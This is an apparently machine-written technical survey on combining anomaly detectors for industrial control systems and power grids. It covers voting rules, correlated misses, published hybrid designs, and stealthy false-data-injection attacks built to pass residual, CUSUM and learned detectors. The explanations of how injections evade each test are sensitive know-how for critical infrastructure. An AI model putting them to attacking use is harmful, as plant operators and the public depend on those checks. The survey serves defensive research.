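Suppose three detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of normal windows and each miss 40% of attacks. If their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one detector raises an alarm on a normal window is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. Under the "any" rule, where one alarm is enough, an attack escapes only if all three detectors miss it. If misses are also independent, the probability of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The last column of the table instead assumes that all three miss exactly the same attacks.

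| Rule | False alarms | Misses, if independent | Misses, if on the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Any of three | 14.3% | 6.4% | 40% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 35.2% | 40% |
| All three | 0.01% | 78.4% | 40% |

Comparing the miss rates of 40% and 6.4% is unfair to the single detector, which would also miss fewer attacks if the operator lowered its threshold and accepted 14.3% false alarms. A fair comparison holds the combined false-alarm rate at 5%. Under "any", if false alarms are independent, each detector's false-alarm rate must then be 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%. Dividing 5% by three gives almost the same figure and keeps the combined rate within 5% even without independence, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the three.

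Each detector needs a stricter threshold to reach a 1.7% false-alarm rate, so it misses more attacks. How many more depends on the distribution of its scores. Suppose, for illustration, that normal scores follow a bell curve and that attacks shift this curve upwards without changing its shape. A detector that misses 40% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate will then miss 59% at 1.7%. The next table gives the results for each rule when the combined false-alarm rate is 5% and the detectors' false alarms are independent. Its last column covers attacks that one detector always catches and that do not change the other two detectors' scores.

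| Rule | False alarms, each detector | Misses, each detector | Combined misses, if independent | Combined misses, if on the same attacks | Misses when only one detector responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% or 95% |
| Any of three | 1.7% | 59% | 20% | 59% | 0% |
| Two of three | 13.5% | 21% | 12% | 21% | 75% |
| All three | 36.8% | 6% | 17% | 6% | 86% |

If three detectors miss attacks independently, raising an alarm when any of them fires reduces misses from 40% for a single detector to 20% at the same false alarm rate. If they all miss the same attacks, this rule increases misses to 59%. Between these extremes, the rule is no better than a single detector once all three share the same outcome, hit or miss, on about half of the attacks.

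Voting works best when the detectors flag the same attacks but raise false alarms at different times. The vote then removes most of the false alarms, so each detector can have a looser threshold. However, voting misses an attack that only one detector flags. Operators add layers against stealthy attacks to catch these cases, where data shaped to pass some detectors still trips another. They therefore need an "any" rule or one close to it, and have to accept either more false alarms or stricter thresholds.

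False alarms from different detectors are seldom independent in a plant. A pump taken out for maintenance may trigger all three detectors at once, so the "any" rule adds fewer false alarms than the table implies, and voting removes fewer. Engineers can measure the combined false-alarm rate on normal data held out of training, but Shi and colleagues found that this rate may not hold on later data.

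### How far misses coincide

The benefit of layering depends largely on whether the detectors miss the same attacks. Their misses overlap partly because they read the same sensors and often learn from the same data from normal operation. For example, a linear autoencoder and a residual test can miss nearly the same attacks.

Misses can coincide even when the detectors have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of easy attacks and 70% of hard ones, and half of all attacks are hard. Each detector then misses 40% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, all three miss the same 17% of attacks, compared with 6.4% if every attack had the same 40% chance of being missed by each detector.

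The gap is much larger for the eight detectors that Wolsing and colleagues ran on SWaT. Individually, they missed between 6 and 23 of the 36 attacks. Multiplying their miss rates, which assumes independent misses, gives an expected 0.02 attacks missed by all eight, but all eight missed the same three attacks.

Engineers can measure the overlap between two detectors by counting the attacks that both detect, that only one detects and that neither detects. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 20 of 50 attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 8 attacks, and B would catch the other 12 that A missed. If both miss 15 attacks in the recording, adding B under "any" catches only 5 of A's 20 misses, before allowing for the stricter thresholds. The correlation between their misses is then 0.58, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

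These counts should use the thresholds the detectors will have when combined, and the unit should be attacks rather than readings, so that a few long attacks don't dominate. A few dozen attacks give only a rough estimate. Wolsing and colleagues published the alarms of their eight detectors on SWaT and WADI as *Artifact* (2023), so other researchers can count the overlap for any pair.

Most plants have no recorded attacks, but engineers can still compare how two detectors rank the same normal readings. Schubert, Wojdanowski and colleagues point out in *On Evaluation of Outlier Rankings and Outlier Scores* that the usual performance measures do not show how similar two detectors are, and they treat the similarity of rankings as a separate question. But different rankings of normal data are weak evidence about misses, because two detectors can respond to different noise and still both miss a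 consistent injection.

Adding known falsifications to normal data gives more direct evidence, but only about those falsifications. An adaptive attacker can also look for attacks that every detector misses, so the overlap in misses measured on a recording may understate the overlap under such an attacker.

### Four published designs

A fair test of a hybrid detector would compare its misses with those of its best component detector at the same false-alarm rate. Published evaluations often report accuracy or F1 instead, or compare the hybrid with other researchers' systems.

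Elnour, Meskin and Khan (2020), in *Hybrid Attack Detection Framework for Industrial Control Systems*, connect a one-dimensional convolutional network and an isolation forest in series. The network extracts features from the continuous signals in SWaT, and the forest receives these features together with the on-or-off states of the actuators. They trained the two models separately, using only normal data, so a plant with no recorded attacks could use this design. The design may also ease the forest's difficulty with long windows, since the network can summarise a stretch of signal before the forest makes its random cuts. Elnour and colleagues report better detection on SWaT than other published methods, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from combining the two models.

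In *Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System*, Aboah Boateng and Bruce (2023) run two detectors in parallel, one on discrete signals such as valve states and one on continuous signals. Each detector scores a reading by how far it lies in the tails of the normal data. The detectors are trained only on data from normal operation, after a first step discards apparent outliers. On SWaT, this step removed exactly 10% of the normal data (49,680 of 496,800 rows). The system raises a final alarm when it has flagged at least 80% of the readings in a 30-second window.

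The paper's text requires both detectors to flag a reading before raising an alarm, but its printed algorithm requires only one. If the detectors were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, requiring both would flag 0.25% of normal readings, while requiring only one would flag 9.75%. The paper reports an F1 of 0.93 on SWaT, compared with 0.882 for an earlier design that used two isolation forests. On WADI, it reports a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.92, but that precision and recall give an F1 of only 0.84.

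*RHAD* (2025) combines five detectors that read network traffic and process data: a transformer network, an autoencoder with memory of earlier inputs, a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine. A random forest, unlike an isolation forest, learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) adjusts the detectors' weights while the system runs. If their average confidence falls below 0.8, it reassigns or replaces detectors. The final vote covers the last ten intervals and gives less weight to older outputs, so an output from three intervals ago counts about 41% as much as a current one.

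This design needs labelled attacks, which the team divided among the training, validation and test sets. On a dataset from a simulated control network, the ensemble was 99.19% accurate, compared with 98.35% for its best member. On a water testbed, the figures were 98.35% and 96.33%. The ensemble therefore made about half as many errors as its best member, but accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, so these figures don't show which fell. The team also removed one component at a time in tests on the water data, and performance fell most when all the members had the same architecture. This supports using diverse detectors, at least against attacks of the types used in training.

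*A Hybrid Deep Autoencoders and Random Forest Framework* (Albarrak, Ghaleb and colleagues, 2026) combines its detectors by stacking, which feeds their outputs to a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The logistic regression receives the random forest's estimated probability of attack, the short list of numbers into which the autoencoder compresses each input, and the autoencoder's reconstruction of that input. The team trained the forest and autoencoder on half of the data and the logistic regression on another 30%, then tested on the remaining 20%. The data came from a testbed of connected devices, including a refrigerator, a thermostat and a weather station, as well as readings from an industrial protocol. About 80% of the attacks were recorded network intrusions, and the rest were false readings that the team generated to stay within the normal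 statistical range.

| Model | Attacks missed | False-alarm rate, by record |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 16.92% | 0.22% |
| Random forest with autoencoder features | 13.74% | 0.58% |
| Full hybrid with logistic regression | 11.75% | 0.49% |

The full hybrid missed nearly a third fewer attacks than the random forest alone, but raised more than twice as many false alarms. A lower threshold would also have reduced the forest's misses. The published figures don't show whether the hybrid would still miss fewer attacks if both had the same false-alarm rate.

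The overall miss rate probably also understates how often the hybrid missed the stealthy false readings, which made up only a fifth of the attacks. When the false readings were cruder, the random forest alone missed only 2.6% of all attacks. If the network intrusions were no harder to detect in the stealthy version of the test, most of the hybrid's misses there were false readings, and it missed about half of those readings. Albarrak and colleagues consider its overall detection rate of 88.25% too low for reliable deployment. They add that both the forest and the autoencoder score each record separately, so a slow drift can go undetected if each step stays within the normal reconstruction error.

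## Evidence from theory: which attacks a second test can and cannot expose

Algebra alone shows that if two detectors compute nearly the same quantity, both will miss an attack that leaves it unchanged, whatever the plant and the thresholds. For other attacks, theory gives a limit on the damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and adding another test can lower that limit.

### False data that leave the residual unchanged

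The best-known result of this kind concerns power grids, and Liu, Ning and Reiter published it in 2009. Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings z and picks a = Hc, where H is the grid's table of coefficients and c is any false change in the state. Least squares then gives

x̂ₐ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The residuals become

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

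The estimate shifts by c, and every residual keeps its old value.

In the three-meter example, H = (1, 1, 2), so c = 1 turns the unaltered readings (10.1, 9.9, 20.0) into (11.1, 10.9, 22.0). The estimate is (11.1 + 10.9 + 44.0)/6 = 11.0. The residuals are still 0.10, −0.10 and 0.00, so J is still 2. By contrast, raising only the first meter by 1 took J to 105. With c = 100, J would also be 2, although an operator would presumably question a flow of 110.

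Other tests on the same residuals do no better. The largest-normalised-residual test uses the same three residuals as before the attack. A lower limit on J doesn't help either, because the altered readings still contain their real noise.

The attacker has to change every meter for which Hc is not zero, which here means all three. If the third meter is out of reach, its error 2c must be zero, so c is zero and this attack is impossible. The attacker can still raise the other two readings without crossing the threshold. With a threshold of 22.7, which gives one false alarm a day, this moves the estimate from 10.00 to at most 10.14, whereas the error is unlimited if no meter is protected. To rule out the attack, a grid with *n* unknowns needs at least *n* protected meters, chosen so that they determine the state by themselves. With fewer, some false change c always leaves all the protected readings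 unchanged.

### Readings that every layer accepts

A linear autoencoder trained on this plant learns the same line, (x, x, 2x). It reconstructs (11.1, 10.9, 22.0) as about (11, 11, 22), with a squared error of 0.02, the same as for the unaltered readings. Adding c times (1, 1, 2) to the readings shifts the input and the output equally, so the error doesn't change. A real network learns the line's direction slightly wrong, so its score grows slightly with c. But the score also grows when real demand rises, and a threshold fitted on normal data already allows for that.

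An isolation forest on the raw readings does not use the line. Its score depends on how common values near 11 and 22 are, so it raises no alarm if demand ranges from 5 to 15 over a day. It raises one only if 11.0 is unusual for the plant, for example because demand there never exceeds 10.5. Even then, the forest would score the false readings like the highest demand in its training data, so a threshold low enough to catch them would flag that demand too.

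A detector's acceptance region is the set of readings that keep its score below the threshold. Under the "any" rule, an attacker needs readings that achieve the goal and lie in every layer's acceptance region. A new layer helps only if it removes readings from this shared region that the attacker could have used. For example, a range check that rejects every demand above 15 does not stop an attacker who wants to convince the control centre that demand is 11.

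Voting lets more attacks go undetected than a rule that raises an alarm when any one detector does. Under a two-of-three rule, if the residual test and the linear autoencoder both accept a consistent injection, an alarm from the third detector has no effect.

A redundant layer can also make detection worse. Suppose an operator allows one false alarm a day and splits that allowance equally between the residual test and the linear autoencoder. The threshold for J then rises from 22.7 to 24.1, and the first meter can read 0.41 too high without an alarm, compared with 0.39 before. Because the two detectors raise their false alarms at the same moments, an engineer who measured the combined rate would find that the threshold could stay at 22.7. The autoencoder would then cause no extra misses, but it still wouldn't detect any attack that the residual test misses.

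A layer can shrink the shared region only if it uses information that the others don't, such as a protected meter or the readings from a minute ago. If demand normally changes by less than 0.05 a second, a forecast will expose a jump from 10 to 11. The attacker can still reach the false value of 11 by raising c slowly, but this takes longer.

### Nonlinear grids and learned detectors

The algebra above uses a linear model, but real alternating-current grids are nonlinear. Xiao and Weng show that the same limit applies to these grids. The readings that the physics allows form a curved surface of all points h(x) instead of a line, and J still depends only on the distance from the readings to that surface.

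Suppose an attacker who knows h replaces z with z + h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). The altered readings equal h(x̂ + c) + r, so they are as far from the surface point h(x̂ + c) as the original readings were from h(x̂). The estimator searches for the nearest point on the surface, which can't be farther away than h(x̂ + c). J therefore can't rise, however strongly the surface curves.

Knowing h exactly means knowing the parameters of every line, which few outsiders do. Xiao and Weng assume only that the attacker has recordings of the grid's measurements, knows the standard form of the power-flow equations, and can alter the readings. They prove that if a neural network has learned to reproduce the recorded readings exactly, false readings made from this knowledge pass the test at least as often as normal ones. That condition is unrealistic because the readings include noise, and a network with a middle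 layer narrower than the list of readings cannot reproduce all of that noise. Their simulations show how close an attacker can come to this ideal case.

The simulations used six standard grids with 14 to 200 buses, real demand profiles from Pittsburgh, 2% meter noise and 1,440 recorded snapshots per grid. The chi-square test and a learned detector that uses reconstruction error each checked the false readings. Both had thresholds that about 95% of normal readings pass.

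| Size of the false change, relative to the standard attack | Pass the chi-square test | Pass the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

At the standard size, the false readings raised about as many alarms as normal operation would. At three times that size, 7.6% of them raised a chi-square alarm, compared with 5% of normal readings. Over 1,000 snapshots, an operator would count 76 alarms instead of the usual 50, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the false alarms were independent. The learned detector would have shown almost no difference.

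Attacks passed less often when Xiao and Weng gave the attacker 144 recorded snapshots instead of 1,440. The pass rate also fell, gradually at first and then sharply, as they reduced the number of meters the attacker could alter on the 14-bus grid. They did not test detectors that look for changes over time.

The learned detector let more false readings through than the physical test at every size. One reason may be that an autoencoder passes any reading it can rebuild, which can include physically impossible ones. A toy example that Xiao and Weng use for a different purpose illustrates this. Suppose the only possible readings are squares, so none is negative. An encoder that takes the cube root and a decoder that cubes the result rebuild every possible reading perfectly, but they also rebuild −8, which can never occur. Adding this autoencoder to a physical test would remove nothing from the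 shared region.

### Limits on the damage from undetected attacks

A test can be useful even if it never detects a particular attacker, because staying below its threshold limits what the attacker can do. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never raise an alarm, from hidden attacks, which raise alarms at the same rate as normal operation.

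Murguia and Ruths calculate how far a zero-alarm attack can push the Kalman filter's estimate from the plant's true state. They assume the strongest possible attacker, who knows the model, the filter and the detector, and can read and change every sensor measurement in real time.

With one sensor, the calculation is simple. The filter corrects its estimate by a fixed multiple of the residual, so a false residual pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. The largest residual that raises no chi-square alarm is √α standard deviations, where α is the threshold. If a fraction F of any error survives to the next step, the pushes add up to

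(size of one push) × (1 + F + F² + …) = (size of one push)/(1 − F)

With F = 0.9, the error settles at ten times a single push. The general bound for many sensors has the same form and is also proportional to √α.

Against CUSUM, the attacker can hold the distance z_k at the bias b for as long as needed, because the running total then stops growing. The long-run bound is the same as before with √b in place of √α, so the bound under the chi-square test is √(α/b) times as large. For two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, Murguia and Ruths put this ratio at two or more, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, a 2% false-alarm rate and b = 6, the ratio was 1.28.

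The ratio is larger at false-alarm rates that would be acceptable in a plant. The next table applies the formula to two sensors that each report once a second, with b = 2.2.

| Average time between false alarms | Chi-square threshold α | Attacker's room, chi-square relative to CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 hour | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| 1 day | 22.7 | 3.2 |
| 30 days | 29.5 | 3.7 |

With the chi-square test, an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to raise α, which lets the attacker push harder at every step without being detected. With CUSUM, the operator can raise the threshold τ and keep b fixed. A higher τ allows a larger push once, at the start of the attack, and the effect of that push fades if F is below 1. However, it also delays the alarm for attacks that exceed b. If such an attack adds 2 to the total at each step, doubling τ from 20 to 40 delays the alarm from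 the eleventh step to the twenty-first.

To make full use of that first push, the attacker has to know the current CUSUM total, which the plant doesn't send over its network. Murguia and Ruths count this as a security advantage of CUSUM. The advantage seems small, because an attacker who keeps z_k at or below b from the start never raises the total and doesn't need to know it.

When both tests run, the chi-square test caps the largest single deviation and CUSUM caps the average. Suppose three sensors give z_k an average of 3 in normal operation, and b = 4. An attacker who pushes z_k to 10 for one step adds 6 to the CUSUM total. Each normal step then removes 1 on average, so the attacker has to wait about six steps before repeating the push. Over the seven steps, z_k averages 4, which equals b.

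These bounds apply only when old errors die out, which doesn't happen in a water tank. A tank that is 10 centimetres fuller than the controller estimates stays 10 centimetres fuller until something corrects it, so F = 1 and the error grows for as long as the attack lasts. CUSUM still helps, because it reduces the error an attacker can add at each step by the same ratio. With two sensors and one false alarm a day, an attacker would need about 3.2 times as long as under the chi-square test to cause the same error, which may give someone time to check the tank.

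*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea in a method for comparing detectors. The method sets the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause against the average time between false alarms. Detection rates would not distinguish the detectors, because an attack designed to avoid alarms has a detection rate of zero against all of them. According to *Detecting stealthy attacks against industrial control systems based on residual skewness analysis* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2019), Urbina and colleagues turned to limiting the damage because existing methods could not detect stealthy attacks effectively.

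An operator could also change the threshold at random from one period to the next, as *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests, so that some periods have few false alarms and others tightly limit what an attacker can do undetected.

These results apply only to attacks that raise no alarms. A hidden attack, which keeps alarms at their usual rate, can exceed the bounds because the test doesn't limit how false a reading can be once it raises an alarm. If operators expect one false alarm a day and dismiss it, the attacker can falsify one reading a day by any amount.

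### Further tests on the same residual

An attacker does the most damage under the chi-square test or CUSUM by holding the residual at a constant value. Without an attack, residuals scatter on both sides of zero. Neither test can detect this difference, because both square the residuals, which removes their signs.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) adds two tests for each sensor. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks a recent window of residuals by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. In normal operation the two sums are about equal. The runs test counts unbroken stretches of rising or falling residuals and raises an alarm if there are too many or too few.

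To evade the signed-rank test, an attacker has to balance the rank sums of the positive and negative residuals. The most damaging way is to put some residuals at the chi-square threshold and keep the rest just below zero, where they offset the least damage. If the small negative residuals are a share g of the window, they take the lowest ranks, which add up to about g² of the total. Balance requires g² = 1/2, so g is about 71%. Only about 29% of the residuals can then sit at the threshold, a limit that Bonczek and colleagues derive for long windows. Shorter windows allow a larger share. With 100 residuals and a 5% false-alarm rate, their formula allows 37 at the threshold.

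The effect on the attacker depends on which other test is running. For one sensor, with a chi-square threshold that gives one false alarm a day and a CUSUM bias just above 1, the largest average residual that an attacker can sustain over long windows is:

| Tests in use | Largest average residual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.4 |
| Chi-square and signed-rank | 1.3 |
| CUSUM | 1.0 |
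| CUSUM and signed-rank | 0.54 |

In the last row, CUSUM requires the squared residuals to average no more than 1, so the 29% that do the damage can reach only 1.85. The signed-rank test reduces the attacker's room by 71% under the chi-square test and by nearly half under CUSUM. Sharing the daily false alarm equally between the signed-rank and chi-square tests would raise the chi-square threshold only from 4.4 to 4.5 standard deviations. Both tests use the same residual, but the signed-rank test, unlike the linear autoencoder, uses information that the chi-square test discards, namely the residual's sign.

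Bonczek and colleagues simulated two attacks on the speed sensor of a small ground vehicle, with every test set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. One attack kept the residual on one side of zero with little scatter. The other made the residual rise three times and then fall once, in a repeating pattern.

| Alarm rate | Signed-rank | Runs | Threshold on the residual | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
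| One-sided error | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each attack set off exactly one of the four tests. The team had designed the attacks to show the patterns that the new tests look for, so the near-perfect rates are weak evidence about attackers in general. The table does confirm that the tests remove different parts of the shared region. In another simulation, an attack that passed both new tests set off CUSUM.

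*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) uses a simpler statistic that needs no stored window. It compares each z_k with its normal median and keeps two counters, one for values above the median and one for values below. Each counter raises an alarm when its side is two steps ahead, which in normal operation happens at about one step in six. A clear change in that rate points to an attack. The method flagged two simulated attacks that left CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. Both attacks replaced the sensor's noise with small, regular values, so z_k was probably below its median too often. The counters ignore how far z_k lies from the median, so an attacker can evade them with large errors at random-looking moments. Bonczek and Bezzo therefore pair them with CUSUM.

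Hu and colleagues tried a third statistic on a simulated water tank. The controller shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. Their attacker reports a level that rises slightly more slowly than the filter predicts, which keeps the residual constant and negative. The tank overflowed 85 seconds after the attack began.

Their detector computes the skewness of the last 100 residuals, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. A constant sequence has undefined skewness, so they first replace about 5% of the residuals with random draws from the normal distribution. This changes almost nothing in normal operation. During the attack, the few random values form a tail on one side of the constant ones, and the skewness rises sharply. A simulated system that controls the acidity of water gave a similar result with the opposite sign.

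The attacker can also mix in random residuals. When 10% were random, skewness still revealed the attack, but at 80% or more Hu and colleagues could no longer identify it easily. At 80%, the average push is only a fifth as large, so the same error takes about five times as long to build up. This delay may defeat the attack on the tank, because the controller shuts the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the reported level must be 0.3 metres behind the real one before then. Hu and colleagues plot skewness over time but don't give a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so their test is hard to compare with the signed-rank test.

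*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) combines three detectors in a simulation of the 14-bus grid and raises an alarm if any of them does. The main detector adds up evidence over time, as CUSUM does. The second looks for strong evidence in a single step, to catch attackers who pause between pushes. The third compares the last 80 chi-square distances with their distribution in normal operation. It sorts them into five ranges that are equally likely when there is no attack, so each should then hold about 16.

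With about 15,000 steps between false alarms, the combination detected the smallest random errors tested after 39.5 steps on average, compared with 48.0 for the main detector alone. It was slightly slower against larger errors because the main detector needed a higher threshold to offset the false alarms from the other two. The extra tests therefore helped mainly against errors too small to fit the main detector's assumptions about attacks.

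If a grid's residuals come from least squares on one set of readings at a time, none of these statistics can expose false data of the form a = Hc. Such data leave the residuals unchanged, including their size, sign, order and skewness. A Kalman filter predicts each reading from earlier ones, so a sudden shift by Hc shows up in full in its residuals at the first step. Kurt and colleagues give this weakness of least squares as a reason for using a Kalman filter in their grid detector. A shift that grows slowly enough can still keep the filter's residuals small.

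An attacker who knows the filter and controls every sensor can also replace the real residuals with invented ones that have the same distribution and no pattern. Every test on the residual then behaves as it does in normal operation. However, the attacker can no longer push the error steadily in a chosen direction. The filter receives no information about the plant, so its error wanders at random. If each second adds an independent error of about 1 millimetre to the estimated level of a tank, the error after an hour is typically about 6 centimetres, compared with 3.6 metres for a constant push of 1 millimetre a second.

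## Evidence from recorded attacks on water testbeds

Wolsing and colleagues have published the most direct measurement of how often detectors miss the same attacks. They trained eight existing detectors on normal data alone, ran them on SWaT and WADI, and compared each one with several ways of combining them. None of the eight is an isolation forest or a plain autoencoder. Seq2SeqNN, a forecasting network that adds up the gap between prediction and measurement over time, is the closest to a residual test.

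A false alarm in this comparison is a continuous alarm that overlaps no attack, however long it lasts.

| Detector | Raises an alarm when | SWaT: caught of 36 | SWaT: false alarms | WADI: caught of 14 | WADI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | readings break a learned rule, such as "level rising, so inlet open" | 30 | 217 | 6 | 3 |
| Seq2SeqNN | readings drift away from a network's forecast | 26 | 37 | 9 | 7 |
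| Gradient | a value rises or falls too steeply | 25 | 64 | 7 | 12 |
| MinMax | a value leaves its normal range | 23 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| TABOR | the sequence and timing of plant states look wrong | 19 | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| PASAD | a signal departs from its usual pattern over time | 16 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Steadytime | a value stays frozen too long | 14 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Histogram | values have an unusual distribution | 13 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

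Invariant caught the most attacks on SWaT, but it raised 217 false alarms in four days, about one every 27 minutes. On WADI it caught fewer than half the attacks. MinMax, which only checks each sensor's range, had the best time-aware F1 of the eight detectors on both plants (0.56 and 0.58).

### Simple voting on SWaT

Wolsing and colleagues then applied voting rules to the raw alarms. Next, they cleaned the alarms by lengthening those from some detectors and dropping very short ones from others, and applied the rules again.

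| Rule | Caught of 36, raw | False alarms, raw | Caught of 36, cleaned | False alarms, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 33 | 160 | 32 | 40 |
| Two or more | 30 | 68 | 29 | 15 |
| Three or more | 26 | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| Majority (four or more) | 17 | 34 | 16 | 6 |
| Five or more | 14 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Optimised weights | 29 | 11 | 28 | 6 |

With raw alarms, "any" missed three attacks, compared with six for the best single detector. Its false alarm count was also lower, at 160 compared with 217, but this is an artifact of how alarms are counted, since "any" is in alarm whenever Invariant is. When alarms from several detectors run together, they count as one, and if any part of the joined alarm overlaps an attack, none of it counts as false. Time-aware precision, which accounts for duration, fell from 0.55 for Invariant to 0.21 for "any".

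MinMax is a fairer baseline because an operator could tolerate its nine false alarms in four days. The "any" rule cut misses from MinMax's 13 to 3 but added 151 false alarms, about 15 for each extra attack caught. The "two or more" rule cut misses to 6 and added about eight false alarms for each extra attack caught.

For each of the stricter rules, some single detector caught at least as many attacks with no more false alarms. Seq2SeqNN caught 26 attacks, as many as the "three or more" rule, with 37 false alarms instead of 60. MinMax caught more attacks than the majority rule and raised fewer false alarms. Histogram caught 13 attacks with no false alarms, compared with four attacks for the "all" rule.

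Cleaning the alarms cut the false alarms from "three or more" from 60 to 7, fewer than two a day, and lost only one attack. Wolsing and colleagues conclude that simple rules become usable once the alarms are clean. But cleaning also helped the single detectors. After cleaning, Gradient alone caught 26 attacks and missed 10, with two false alarms, so it caught more attacks than "three or more" and raised fewer false alarms. Compared with cleaned Gradient, "two or more" missed three fewer attacks but raised 13 more false alarms, and "any" missed six fewer but raised 38 more.

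Both sides of that comparison are questionable because Wolsing and colleagues designed the cleaning steps after seeing how the detectors behaved around attacks in the same SWaT recording. Many of Gradient's false alarms came just after an attack, while the plant was recovering, and an extra minute of alarm can make such an alarm count as a detection. In a recording with 36 attacks in four days, a longer alarm is also more likely to overlap an attack by chance.

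### The ceiling set by optimised weights

The last row of the table comes from a search program that tried many combinations of eight weights and a threshold and kept the one with the best time-aware F1. With raw alarms, that combination scored 0.67, against 0.56 for MinMax. It removed 6 of MinMax's 13 misses while adding two false alarms, a result that no simple rule came close to matching.

However, the program scored each combination on the test attacks themselves. An operator without recorded attacks can't run that search, so the result is roughly the best that a weighted vote of these eight detectors could achieve on SWaT if someone knew the right weights. Some of the weights would be hard to justify in advance. MinMax got 0.99, exactly the threshold, so it could raise an alarm alone. PASAD got −0.91, so an alarm from PASAD nearly cancelled one from MinMax. Wolsing and colleagues suspect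 that the program used PASAD as a filter because PASAD's alarms sometimes covered no attack.

The figure is an upper limit only for the score the program maximised. With cleaned alarms, Wolsing and colleagues found weights by hand that detected 29 attacks with three false alarms, whereas the optimised weights detected 28 with six.

### WADI, and rules carried from one plant to the other

The WADI results support layering most strongly. Seq2SeqNN, the single detector that caught the most attacks, missed 5 of 14 and raised 7 false alarms. The "two or more" rule missed 1 attack and raised 4 false alarms, or 2 after cleaning. The cleaning steps are less suspect here because they came from the other plant. The optimised weights caught fewer attacks than the "two or more" rule, 10 on raw alarms and 11 on cleaned ones.

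However, the alarms behind this result were long. "Three or more" raised 10 false alarms on WADI, against four for "two or more", even though it can only be in alarm when "two or more" is too. The extra false alarms must be fragments of longer "two or more" alarms, probably ones that overlapped an attack and so were not counted as false. The time-aware precision of "two or more" was only 0.36, against 0.75 for MinMax. An operator would have had few separate alarms to investigate, but they would often have been on before an attack began or after it ended.

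Wolsing and colleagues also tried to learn the fusion rule, which combines the detectors' alarms, on one plant and use it on the other. The detectors themselves still learned from normal data at the plant where they would run. The next table compares these learned rules with two that need no learning, all on cleaned alarms. Each cell gives attacks caught, false alarms and time-aware F1.

| Rule | Learned on WADI, used on SWaT | Learned on SWaT, used on WADI |
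|---|---|---|
| Two or more (not learned) | 29 / 15 / 0.46 | 13 / 2 / 0.37 |
| Three or more (not learned) | 25 / 7 / 0.51 | 8 / 8 / 0.49 |
| Optimised weights | 18 / 11 / 0.47 | 10 / 2 / 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 25 / 13 / 0.61 | 9 / 1 / 0.57 |
| Support vector machine | 21 / 12 / 0.55 | 11 / 9 / 0.67 |
| Neural network | 27 / 18 / 0.64 | 11 / 3 / 0.71 |
| Most frequent outcome for each alarm pattern | 20 / 17 / 0.49 | 11 / 6 / 0.67 |

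On SWaT, the weights optimised on WADI missed 18 attacks, while those optimised on SWaT itself missed eight. Much of what the search had found was therefore specific to one recording. The other learned rules did better, and Wolsing and colleagues regard the approach as promising, mainly because of the time-aware scores.

Judging by attacks caught and false alarms, I expect most operators would prefer the simple rules. On SWaT, for every learned rule, one of the two counting rules caught at least as many attacks with fewer false alarms. On WADI, the "two or more" rule beat every learned rule on both measures, except that logistic regression raised one fewer false alarm.

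The learned rules have a higher F1 score because they match the start and end of each attack more closely, which matters less to someone who needs to know that an attack is under way.

### Ensembles trained on labelled attacks

Wolsing and colleagues list several earlier ensembles that learned from labelled attacks and gained far less. Combining seven detectors by voting or stacking improved F1 by less than one point, and stacking two deep networks improved it by at most 0.41 points. A third ensemble gained 0.14 points, which closed a third of the gap to 100%, because its best detector already had an F1 of 99.58% and left little for the fusion rule to correct.

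High scores from detectors trained on known attacks are weak evidence that they can detect new ones, as Kus and colleagues showed in 2022 by leaving attack types out of the training data. The data came from a gas pipeline testbed and contained 35 types of attack in seven categories. When they left out false parameter commands, a random forest's detection rate for that category fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. A recurrent network's detection rate for false state commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was left out. Precision hardly changed, so a developer tracking only precision would not have noticed these drops.

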